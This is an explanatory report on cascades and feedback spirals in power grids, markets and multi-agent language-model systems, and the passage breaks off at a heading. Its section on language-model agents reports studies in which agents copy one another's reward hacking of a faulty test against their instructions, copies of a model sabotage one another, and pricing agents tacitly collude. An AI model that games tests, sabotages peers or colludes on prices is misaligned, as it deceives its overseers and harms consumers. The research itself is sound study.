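In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin imagine how such interactions could become far worse in a future grid where AI agents manage homes, trade power and advise the grid's operators. Their scenario is a thought experiment that they did not simulate.

In one scenario, a spiral begins with a favorable forecast for renewable energy. Several trading programs treat the forecast as a signal to buy, and the price rises. Other programs follow the trend, the trade press reports it, and more buyers arrive until an unexpected event or profit-taking causes a crash. The starting point is odd, since plentiful wind and sun normally make electricity cheaper. Traders also have to resell or use what they buy by delivery, or settle the difference at the imbalance price, which limits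 how long a bubble can last.

Next, pricing programs learn to match each other's increases. Elsewhere, programs that did not learn have driven prices up this way. AEMC recounts how one bookseller's program on Amazon charged 1.27 times its competitor's price for a textbook, while the competitor's program charged 0.9983 times the first seller's price. The two rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round, and it eventually reached $23 million. A price cap would stop such a climb in a power market, and other suppliers could stop it sooner.

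Darius and colleagues then add programs that bet against trends and others that send misleading signals. They expect this mixture to produce chaos, by analogy with other systems that combine fast reinforcement with slower correction. They give no equations for the market, so nobody can calculate whether or when chaos would occur.

In the last part, the agents that balance the grid develop their own code for exchanging information. The code works well in familiar conditions, but human operators cannot read it. An attacker learns to imitate it and sends false messages, or an internal fault disrupts it. The agents stop coordinating, protective mechanisms fail, and outages spread until large areas lose power. Because nobody understands the messages, it takes longer to find the cause and restore power.

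Real events support some of the links. The study cites a 2015 cyberattack that cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian households, and Italy's 2003 blackout, in which failures spread between the power and communication networks, but neither began with agents that had invented a code. In the one experiment it cites on learned communication in smart grids, communication fell by up to 30 to 40 percent and voltage stayed at least as stable as before.

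The scenario's weakest point is the connection between the market and the blackout. Bubbles and collusion raise electricity prices, but agents that control equipment cause the outages in the last part, which could happen even if every price were competitive. In a market like Australia's, the operator also checks the network's limits before telling each power station how much to produce. AEMC sees this as a safeguard for the physical grid, however strange the bids, as long as sellers follow those instructions.

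## Automatic disconnection and the spread of failure through a grid

Protective equipment works without instructions from a market operator. A relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point on the grid, and if the reading crosses a set limit, it opens a switch within a fraction of a second. This prevents fires and damage to machines. But each disconnection changes the readings elsewhere and sometimes pushes them across another relay's limit.

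Relays and backup-power controls are agents that follow fixed rules and do not learn. The evidence about them comes mostly from measured events on real grids.

### Five lines into a city

Suppose five identical lines share a city's supply equally. Each can carry 100 megawatts and disconnects itself above that. If one fails, the other four take over its load:

| Load on each of five lines | Load on each of four | Result |
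|---|---|---|
| 75 | 93.75 | The four hold |
| 79 | 98.75 | The four hold |
| 81 | 101.25 | All fail |
| 85 | 106.25 | All fail |

In practice, one of the four overloaded lines would disconnect slightly before the others. If the original five lines each carried 85 megawatts, the remaining three would then carry about 142 megawatts each, so the failure would speed up.

With N lines of capacity C, the city survives the loss of one line if each carries no more than

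C × (1 − 1/N),

which is 80 megawatts here. Normal operation gives no sign of this limit. At 79 and at 81, all five lines run well below capacity, yet the same fault costs the city one line in the first case and its whole supply in the second.

Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single large element. If five lines carry 75 megawatts each, two simultaneous failures would leave 125 on each of the other three, and those would fail too. So the rule protects the grid only if each fault disconnects a single element. If a hundred devices with the same settings all disconnect in response to one fault, the grid loses far more than the N-1 calculation allowed for.

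In real networks, power divides among lines according to their electrical properties, so the overload may appear on a line far away. Lines also take minutes to overheat, which often gives operators time to reroute power, but voltage and frequency limits leave them much less time.

### When leaving makes things worse for the rest

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it. Voltage therefore tends to rise when a large customer disconnects and the lines that served it become lightly loaded.

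Whether a disconnection helps or harms the rest of the grid depends on what disconnects:

| Reading | What disconnects | Effect on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency too low | Generators | Falls further |
| Frequency too low | Customers | Recovers |
| Frequency too high | Customers | Rises further |
| Frequency too high | Generators | Recovers |
| Voltage too low | Generators that supply reactive power | Falls further |
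| Voltage too low | Customers | Recovers, and may overshoot |
| Voltage too high | Customers, or generators that absorb reactive power | Rises further |

Suppose ten solar farms all absorb reactive power, and each disconnects when the voltage reaches its own limit. The limits are spaced 2 kilovolts apart, starting at 440 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage for the remaining farms by 1 kilovolt. If the voltage reaches 440, one farm disconnects and the voltage rises to 441, which is too low to disconnect the next farm.

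Now put the limits half a kilovolt apart. The first departure again raises the voltage to 441, but this time two more farms leave. Their departure removes another four, and then the last three go. The feedback factor is the number of further disconnections that each one causes:

voltage rise per disconnection ÷ gap between limits.

It is 0.5 with the wide spacing and 2 with the narrow one. If all ten farms have the same limit, they disconnect together at 440, with no cascade to interrupt. Identical settings are therefore the most dangerous, even when the setting is reasonable for a single farm.

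### Three dips in a minute

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the service area of the Virginia utility Dominion. The failure caused a short circuit, and the line's protection switched the line off. Many short circuits disappear once the current stops, so such lines automatically try to reconnect. This fault was permanent, so the short circuit recurred each time the line tried to reconnect.

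The *Incident Review* from NERC, the organization that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes six short circuits within 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, so the voltage was that low for about a third of a second in total. The grid's protection equipment worked correctly each time. Yet data centers' own equipment disconnected them from the grid, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand.

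Data centers have backup power that takes over at once when the voltage drops. Many battery systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the data center's demand only briefly. Other systems use a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the data center back to the grid by hand.

Some data centers also have controls that count the dips. Typically, if three occur within a minute, the data center switches to its backup system and stays there until someone reconnects it. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours.

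Each rule makes sense on its own. Automatic reconnection restores most lines within seconds, and repeated voltage dips give a data center reason to expect a longer outage. But the line's attempts to reconnect produced the pattern of dips that the counters were set to detect. Based on the timing in NERC's review, waiting slightly over a minute between rounds of attempts would have kept a counter with the typical setting from reaching three, though it would also lengthen the line's outage when a fault is only temporary.

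The data centers had counted the same dips, so they were synchronized, like the water heaters with identical timers, rather than reacting to one another. With less demand on the grid, the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to return to normal. The voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, to bring it down. NERC found no serious danger in this, but noted that planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of customers on this scale.

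### 3,800 megawatts on a July morning

A similar event followed in the same area on February 17, 2025, again involving about 1,500 megawatts. A third, much larger event began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on another of Dominion's 230-kilovolt lines, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the findings of the grid operator PJM and of Dominion, which Dominion labels preliminary.

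The line again tried to reconnect three times from each end, and every short circuit cleared within two or three cycles of the current, or at most a twentieth of a second. The timing was almost the same as two years earlier:

| Short circuit | Seconds after the first, 2024 | Seconds after the first, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Almost immediate |
| 3 | 15.9 | 16 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 21 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 76 |
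| 6 | 81.7 | 81 |

Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 megawatts 24 seconds after the first short circuit, and another 1,099 megawatts at 91 seconds. The timing of the larger loss fits controls that trigger on the third disturbance, but PJM attributes the transfers only to "voltage ride-through performance", a term that could also cover other settings.

Estimates of the total differ. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported more than 3 gigawatts on the day it happened. PJM's demand fell by a net 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205, which PJM rounds to 3,800. Dominion measured a drop of 3,869 megawatts in its own area, 22 percent of the demand there. The two logged losses add up to more than either PJM's or Dominion's figure, perhaps because some demand had already returned.

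The cause of the later loss is also somewhat uncertain. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, the voltage rose when the first data centers disconnected, and the high voltage caused the others to disconnect. That would make the event a small cascade. Each megawatt lost in the first group would have led to the loss of another 0.37 megawatts, well below the 1 megawatt at which such a process sustains itself.

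But the later loss came only ten seconds after the line's last failed attempt to reconnect, so another dip may have caused it. The timestamps also conflict, because PJM's demand had already fallen by the full 3,779 megawatts at 7:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion logged the second loss. Until someone reconciles these records, the evidence for synchronization is much better than that for a cascade.

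The frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. About two and a half times as much demand had disconnected as in 2024, and the frequency moved about twice as far. PJM told power stations to produce less and brought its energy balance back within the permitted limits in nine minutes. The standard allows 30 minutes. Data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

Several things kept this from becoming a blackout. The grid had lost demand, so it had too much power and did not have to cut anyone off. PJM belongs to a much larger grid that covers most of eastern North America, and its exports rose by about 3,200 megawatts within half a minute, which spread the surplus over many more machines. Capacitor banks near the data centers also disconnected automatically as the voltage rose, but disconnecting them lowers the voltage. Operators then connected reactors, which absorb reactive power, and generators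 absorbed more of it too (266 megavars in one nearby example). The published sequence of events lists no generator disconnecting.

The data centers kept running on backup power, and most people in the region would have noticed only flickering lights. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers should have stayed on the grid because the line's protection had worked normally. Dominion requires such large customers to show that they can stay connected through at least six reconnection attempts, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026).

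### Crypto mines in Texas

Texas has had smaller losses more often. Between late 2023 and early 2025, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, and operators in the east recorded 25 times when cryptocurrency mines dropped 100 to 400 megawatts each. NERC (2026) later published a separate review of how crypto mines react to voltage dips during correctly cleared faults.

A loss of 400 megawatts is smaller than the ones in Virginia, but it affects frequency more in Texas than it would in the east, because the Texas grid is much smaller and has only limited connections to its neighbors. Suppose generators with a capacity of 60,000 megawatts are running in Texas and 400,000 in the east, with the same inertia relative to their size. The formula for the rate of change of frequency then implies that losing 400 megawatts in Texas changes the frequency as fast at first as losing about 2,700 in the east.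 A loss the size of the one in July 2026 would change it nearly seven times as fast in Texas as it did in the east.

The losses in Virginia and Texas are firmer evidence of synchronization than the simulated batteries and home controllers, because they happened on working grids. They show that equipment with different owners and no communication between them can remove hundreds or thousands of megawatts within seconds if its settings are similar. The equipment used fixed controls, so the losses are not evidence about learning agents. Anyone who knows the settings of fixed controls can predict how they will react, but the grid's planners in Virginia did not know them. NERC's review recommends that planners require large customers to supply models of how their equipment reacts, and that planners consider these reactions when choosing how quickly a line tries to reconnect.

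NERC also warns that if several data centers reconnected at once, demand would jump suddenly, and operators would have to increase supply as quickly as they had to cut it when the data centers disconnected.

### Demand that pulses

Data centers can also disturb a grid while they stay connected. To train a large AI model, thousands of chips each work on part of a step, exchange their results and begin the next step. They draw close to full power while they calculate and much less while they wait for one another. Because the chips must stay synchronized, their demand rises and falls together, whereas demand from separate households averages out.

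A grid has rhythms of its own. After a disturbance, generators in one region can swing against those in another, typically once every one to ten seconds, and the swings fade. Regular pushes at the same rhythm build them up, as with a child on a swing. If the grid's own swing is r times as long as the training cycle, the swings end up larger than those from a very slow change in demand by a factor of

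1 / √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²],

where ζ, the damping ratio, measures how fast the swings fade when nothing drives them. With ζ = 0.05, each free swing is about 73 percent as large as the one before.

Suppose the grid swings once every four seconds, and a very slow rise and fall in a data center's demand would change the flow on a distant line by 10 megawatts in each direction. For smooth pulses of other lengths, the result would be:

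| Length of training cycle | Amplification | Change in flow |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1.3 | 13 MW |
| 5 seconds | 2.7 | 27 MW |
| 4 seconds | 10 | 100 MW |
| 3 seconds | 1.3 | 13 MW |
| 2 seconds | 0.3 | 3 MW |

The swings would take about ten cycles, or 40 seconds, to reach nearly their full size. At a damping ratio of 0.01, the matching cycle would produce an amplification of 50. Both grids are stable by the usual test because their free swings die out.

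Only cycles close to the grid's rhythm have a large effect, but an operator cannot rely on avoiding them because the length of a training step changes with the model and the number of chips. Abrupt pulses also contain faster rhythms. A 12-second cycle that jumps between high and low power has a component that repeats every four seconds and is a third as strong as the main one. In this example, that component would swing the line's flow by about 33 megawatts. Training runs at different sites would usually have different cycles, so their effects would partly cancel.

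The chips would pulse the same way whatever happened on the grid, so their pulsing is not a feedback spiral. The swings could still start a cascade if they pushed the voltage or the flow on a line past a limit at which equipment disconnects. The Virginia losses began instead with short circuits on a line.

### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

In the April 2025 blackout across continental Spain and Portugal, disconnections led to further disconnections. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout as the most severe on the European power system in more than 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel of 49 experts found no single root cause.

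The grid had been oscillating that morning. The French and Spanish operators followed an agreed procedure that damped the swings but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range, but Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, so little room remained before generators would start to disconnect.

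The collapse took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The generators that disconnected, mostly solar and wind, had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose for those that remained. Less power then flowed out of the southwest, and the lighter load on the lines there raised the voltage again. Small rooftop solar installations also switched off automatically. The second loss in the table came nineteen seconds after the first, and the third came only one second later.

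This was a spiral in the strict sense, because the rising voltage disconnected generators and losing them raised the voltage further. It resembles the ten solar farms with closely spaced limits, except that ENTSO-E found that many real settings did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. A generator that disconnects at a lower voltage than it has to brings the others closer to their limits.

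Equipment that could have slowed the rise in voltage did too little. Many renewable plants operated with a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When such a plant reduced its output, it absorbed less reactive power and the voltage went up. Conventional power stations were supposed to adjust to the voltage, but the rules did not specify how quickly. Some stations absorbed less than the rules required, and they did not lose money for falling short.

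Spain also had reactors that could lower the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' total capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

After so much generation was lost, the frequency fell and an automatic defense plan began disconnecting customers. This is the right response to low frequency, but it could not stop the blackout because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines and raises the voltage further. According to Digital Substation, the blackout was complete at 12:33:29, and the grid had met the N-1 rule in all of the operators' calculations that morning.

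The three Spanish losses in the table total about 2,000 megawatts, little more than half the load that disconnected in Virginia in 2026. Spain also lost smaller plants not counted here, but size does not explain why only Spain had a blackout. When Virginia's data centers disconnected, the voltage rose, but the grid still had equipment ready to lower it and needed less generation afterward. In Spain, each loss removed both power and some of the grid's ability to hold the voltage down, which reduced an already thin margin.

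Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The panel's findings mostly support him. The electronics in solar and wind plants can counteract a rise in voltage by adjusting reactive power within a fraction of a second, but a plant with a fixed power factor does not respond to the voltage. PJM had a milder version of the problem years before data centers began disconnecting from its grid. Many wind and solar plants there disconnected during minor disturbances because of how their owners had set them, and in 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for keeping them connected.

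## Language-model agents that share a model or copy one another

Relays with the same setting disconnect together, even when different companies own them. Agents that run on the same language model can act together for a similar reason, although nobody chose a common setting. A language model is an AI system, like the ones behind chatbots, that generates text using patterns it learned from a large body of writing. A language-model agent uses a language model to read instructions, prices or messages and decide what to do, and other software carries out the decision.

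Two autobidders with identical rules usually bid differently because their advertisers' values and targets differ, and they affect each other only through prices. But thousands of language-model agents can make the same mistaken judgment at once, because a few companies supply all their models. These agents can also read and imitate one another's work and messages.

### Why a thousand agents may be worth less than two

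Suppose 1,000 agents estimate tomorrow's power price, and each is typically off by $10. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel, as the separate households' deviations did, and the average estimate is off by only 32 cents. Now let c be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If one agent's error has a variance of σ², the average of N agents has a variance of

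σ² × [c + (1 − c)/N].

Adding agents shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance approaches cσ² instead of zero. N such agents are as accurate as N / (1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/c.

| Correlation | Typical error, 10 agents | Typical error, 1,000 agents | Independent agents that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.16 | $0.32 | 1,000 |
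| 0.01 | $3.30 | $1.05 | 91 |
| 0.40 | $6.78 | $6.33 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | $8.54 | $8.37 | 1.4 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 among ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The copies bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and each saw the market price before it bet. The market favored the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy working alone. Markets with up to 40 copies did no better.

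Much of the correlation came from preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model toward the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The correlation between models from four different developers was 0.40. Many of the questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have inflated all these figures.

Using different models therefore helps, but perhaps less when the models are more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from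 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, although some of the answers may have been in the training data.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture, to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that measurements of it depend on the baseline, since two models may fail on the same question simply because it is hard. An error that all the agents share moves the market price whatever its cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, since switching some agents to another model won't help with a question that every model finds hard.

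Similar judgments can also lead to similar actions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 copies of a model started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their part of the project the same name. In another test, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because their instructions and histories will differ.

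### How a choice or a cheat spreads

Copying can mislead a group even when every agent reasons correctly. Suppose agents predict one after another whether a price will rise. Each has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, and each can see the earlier predictions. If the first two agents both predict a rise, the third should do the same even if its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Later agents then can't infer the third agent's evidence from its prediction, so the fourth and every agent after it are in the same position as the third.

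If agents follow their own evidence whenever the other evidence is evenly balanced, the probability that the group settles on the wrong answer is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 percent, however many agents join. A majority vote of 100 agents that could not see one another would almost never be wrong. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions, that language-model agents that learn from one another's actions herd in this way once their shared belief is strong enough.

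In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents copy cheating. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected every correct program. The agents had instructions not to trick the test and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on the same OpenAI model, and showed each agent the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Among the other 191 agents, the share that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12 percent at that point. Overall, 44 percent of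 agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Copying cannot explain all of the cheating, because 11 percent of 191 is about 21 agents and the planted cheater had only six neighbors. Most of the first cheats therefore arose separately among agents with the same model and the same problem. The gap between 44 and 2 percent may also overstate the neighbors' influence, because a problem on which many agents are inclined to cheat produces more cheaters and more agents next to a cheater.

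Vaid's smaller experiments isolate copying better because they changed only what an agent could see. When a shared record listed a single cheat as accepted, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9 to 86 percent. Rejecting cheats helped only partly, as 34 percent of agents cheated after seeing 172 cheats of which an AI reviewer had rejected all but one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, whatever its teammates had done.

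These experiments measured how cheating spread on programming tasks. They did not measure failures in markets or grids. In the networks, the cheating stopped on the next problem, when every agent followed the rule.

### Experiments with prices, auctions and trades

In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The researchers instructed them to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices were above the competitive level, and higher when the instructions stressed profit than when they included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's notes, the agent set higher prices. The results held with GPT-5.2, and the researchers found a similar pattern in first-price auctions, where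 the agents kept their bids low. Q-learning bidders had done the same, but only after long training.

The way a company connects the model to the market can determine whether prices stay high or fall toward the competitive level. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that prices stayed high when agents chose a new price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices. Prices moved toward the competitive level when agents saw only a summary of their own profits and periodically chose probabilities for a range of prices. In some markets that mixed the two designs, prices stayed above cost but never settled, because one agent held a high price while the other undercut it, and the first occasionally cut its own price to win back customers.

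Blocking messages between agents does not reliably restore competition. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents without any private channel matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) did collude more when they could talk, and groups that mixed different models did not always collude less.

The experiment closest to a power market produced an upward price spiral. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated ten households with solar panels and ten buyers, all run by the same language model. The local utility bought electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sold it at 20, so any price in between suited both sides, and the equilibrium was 15 cents. Over 100 rounds, the auction price climbed from about 14 cents to 18 and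 was still rising.

The sellers took each sale as a sign that they could ask for slightly more, and buyers kept paying because even 19 cents was less than the utility's price of 20. The utility's price would eventually stop the climb. In the same market, a simple learning rule that mostly repeats its best past bid settled at about 16.5 cents. Supply and demand were balanced and constant, so the simulation does not show how the agents would handle a shortage.

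Some agents already trade with real money. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 contest that gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on their own. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that shared one model and could trade 12 crypto tokens. Their trades showed a cascade that resembled herding, and the researchers think the shared model, instructions and data probably amplified it.

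By contrast, the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes experiments at the US Federal Reserve in which language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Another study, however, found that models copy analysts' ratings when they can see them. None of the studies in the survey applied a standard measure of herding to agents' live trades.

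### What the agents are allowed to do

In advertising, language-model agents mostly handle campaigns rather than individual bids. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), an open standard, lets them find and buy ad space, produce ads and manage accounts. AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand* lists Yahoo! and the ad technology companies PubMatic and Scope3 among its founders. One of the protocol's nine basic tasks launches a campaign with a budget and a schedule, according to PPC Land's *Ad tech industry debates agentic AI protocol amid transparency concerns*.

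An agent with these permissions can commit money. The standard supports human approval before a purchase, but early demonstrations described in Mobile Marketing Reads' *Ad Tech Leaders Launch Open ‘Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)’* suggest this step is optional. Adopting the standard is also voluntary. PYMNTS's *Ad Industry Moves to Set Rules Before AI Agents Control Media Budgets* presents it as an attempt to agree on rules before agents control a large share of spending.

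The auction for each impression still runs on a separate standard, OpenRTB, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)*. *LBM* (2026), which proposes a specially trained model for bidding, argues that language models are poorly suited to the task because bids have to be precise and the models sometimes make things up. For now, a shared error would therefore be more likely to reach the auction through many campaigns changing their budgets or targets on the same day. Ordinary autobidders would then react to the resulting prices. Digiday suggests that agents could eventually trade whole audiences or advertising results instead of single impressions.

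Much less is known about electricity. Lotfi and colleagues say that language models in smart grids have mostly helped other software, for example by forecasting prices, rather than placing bids. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) cites research on using language models to generate bidding strategies, simulate markets and assess grid reliability. This research does not show whether trading companies let agents submit offers, or whether control-room assistants can operate switches or only give advice.

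These permissions determine how directly an error could affect the grid. If an agent can only advise, a person may catch its mistake, but operators at several companies who consult the same model could still receive the same bad advice.

### Can foresight damp a spiral?

A capable agent might avoid a spiral that a fixed rule would enter. If the controller of each of the ten batteries in the opening example had accounted for the other nine responding to the 10-megawatt shortfall, the batteries could have closed the gap exactly by supplying 1 megawatt each.

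Saxena and colleagues tested foresight in a market where expectations feed on themselves. Six agents forecast an asset's price for 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. The price in each round was

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the asset's future income is worth. Higher forecasts raise the price and so partly confirm themselves. The researchers ran a separate market for each of 15 models. Five models produced bubbles, and for four of them the price peaked above 800 on average. Three capable models (GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini) stayed at or very near 60.

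The steady models did not reliably steady others. A market with six different models had bubbles in about half of its 50 runs, although only two of the six produced them on their own. The researchers also placed a single newcomer among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that always produced bubbles:

| Sixth agent | Rounds for the bubble to form | Rounds for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|
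| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |

Both newcomers began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini followed it cautiously, which slowed the bubble. Gemini-3-Flash predicted the others' forecasts and acted on its predictions, which made the bubble sharper and earned it about two thirds more than GPT-5 Mini. Gemini also recognized the experiment, which researchers first ran with people and published in 2008, so prior knowledge may have helped it.

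The payment rule explains why foresight did not stabilize this market. If the other five agents raise their forecasts by 10, the sixth would have to lower its own by 50 to keep the price unchanged, but a forecast that misses the price by more than 7 earns nothing. An agent therefore earns more by predicting the bubble than by resisting it.

Agents have a better chance of looking ahead successfully in markets where following the crowd loses money. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) also ran a market in which high forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect a good price plant too much. Agents that repeated the last price would need about 14 rounds to halve an error in this market. Agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overshot at first but approached the equilibrium quickly, though their instructions had told them how the market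 responds to forecasts.

Delays make the task harder. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), agents managed a supply chain with delayed deliveries. The retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times under a simple restocking rule. The agents said they had counted the goods on the way but still ordered in bursts. One of the three models did about as well as the simple rule in most of the chain. Agents' orders can also differ between repeated runs with identical demand, according to *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026).

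In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (2024), agents that negotiated their orders reduced this amplification by 33 to 66 percent compared with agents that only shared information. Anthropic also saw agents reach agreements when it told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The copies sabotaged one another, but 98 percent of the 120 runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Anthropic suspects this is partly because Mythos 5 was better at foreseeing how others would react. The copies had up to four hours and could leave one another messages, whereas programs in an ad auction have a fraction of a second and usually see only prices.

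## Design rules that damp a spiral before it starts

Foresight made some markets of language-model agents more stable but made the bubble sharper in another, so designers cannot rely on it. Simpler rules can limit how strongly agents react, how old their readings are and how many of them act at once. If each of the ten batteries in the opening example corrected 10 percent of the gap instead of 30, the total correction k would fall from 3 to 1, and the batteries would close the gap in one round.

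### Smaller steps

The simplest damping rule for an ad auction is to cap the bidder's learning rate. A fixed cap can fail on a busy day, though, because extra traffic between updates acts like a higher learning rate. The bidder can avoid this problem by measuring its slack per auction instead of in total.

*Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) gives a safe step size for bidders that use a multiplier to stay within a budget. Where spending reacts most strongly to the multiplier, a bidder may correct at most its whole spending gap in one step, which corresponds to k = 1 for the batteries.

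Their guarantee requires a bidder's own multiplier to affect its spending more than all its rivals' multipliers do together. Suppose an advertiser spends $100 a day and a single rival sets all its prices. When the rival bids 1 percent more, the advertiser pays $1 more for what it still wins, but it also loses some close auctions. It would lose the same auctions by cutting its own bids by 1 percent, so their number determines how far it has to cut to get back to its budget:

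| Spending lost in close auctions | Net change in spending | Cut in bids needed |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | +$0.40 | 0.67% |
| $0.50 | +$0.50 | 1% |
| $0.30 | +$0.70 | 2.3% |

Below 50 cents, the reaction is larger than the change that caused it. Afiouni and Kroer therefore expect instability where an advertiser wins by a wide margin and much weaker rivals set its prices. In one of their examples, bids settle if no advertiser can win 86.6 percent or more of any type of impression. First-price auctions meet the condition automatically.

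Safe steps can be slow to correct errors. Suppose the least sensitive spending reacts a tenth as strongly as the most sensitive, and rivals' influence is two thirds of the bidder's own, as in the 60-cent case. The theorem then guarantees only that errors halve about every 20 rounds.

Snap's existing controller adjusts the size of its bid steps to the market's behavior. According to Apparaju and colleagues, it adds up the bid's recent movements and divides the total by the distance between the first bid and the last. A steady climb from 1.0 to 1.4 gives a ratio of 1, while the sequence 1.0, 1.4, 1.0, 1.4, 1.1 gives 15. The steps grow when the ratio is 1 and shrink when it passes a threshold. The ratio is the same whoever caused the swings, so a rival that overshoots could slow down a bidder that was working well.

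No cap can stop the three-bidder ring from cycling, because its swings grow even when bids change continuously. If the bidders adjust at speeds r₁, r₂ and r₃, the swings grow at a rate of

0.5 × ∛(r₁r₂r₃).

Slowing one bidder to an eighth of its speed halves this rate, but the rate stays above zero at any positive speed. For the same reason, a speed cap would not eliminate the chaos that Anagnostides and colleagues found in continuous bidding. Slowing a spiral still gives people more time to notice it.

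### Smoother signals

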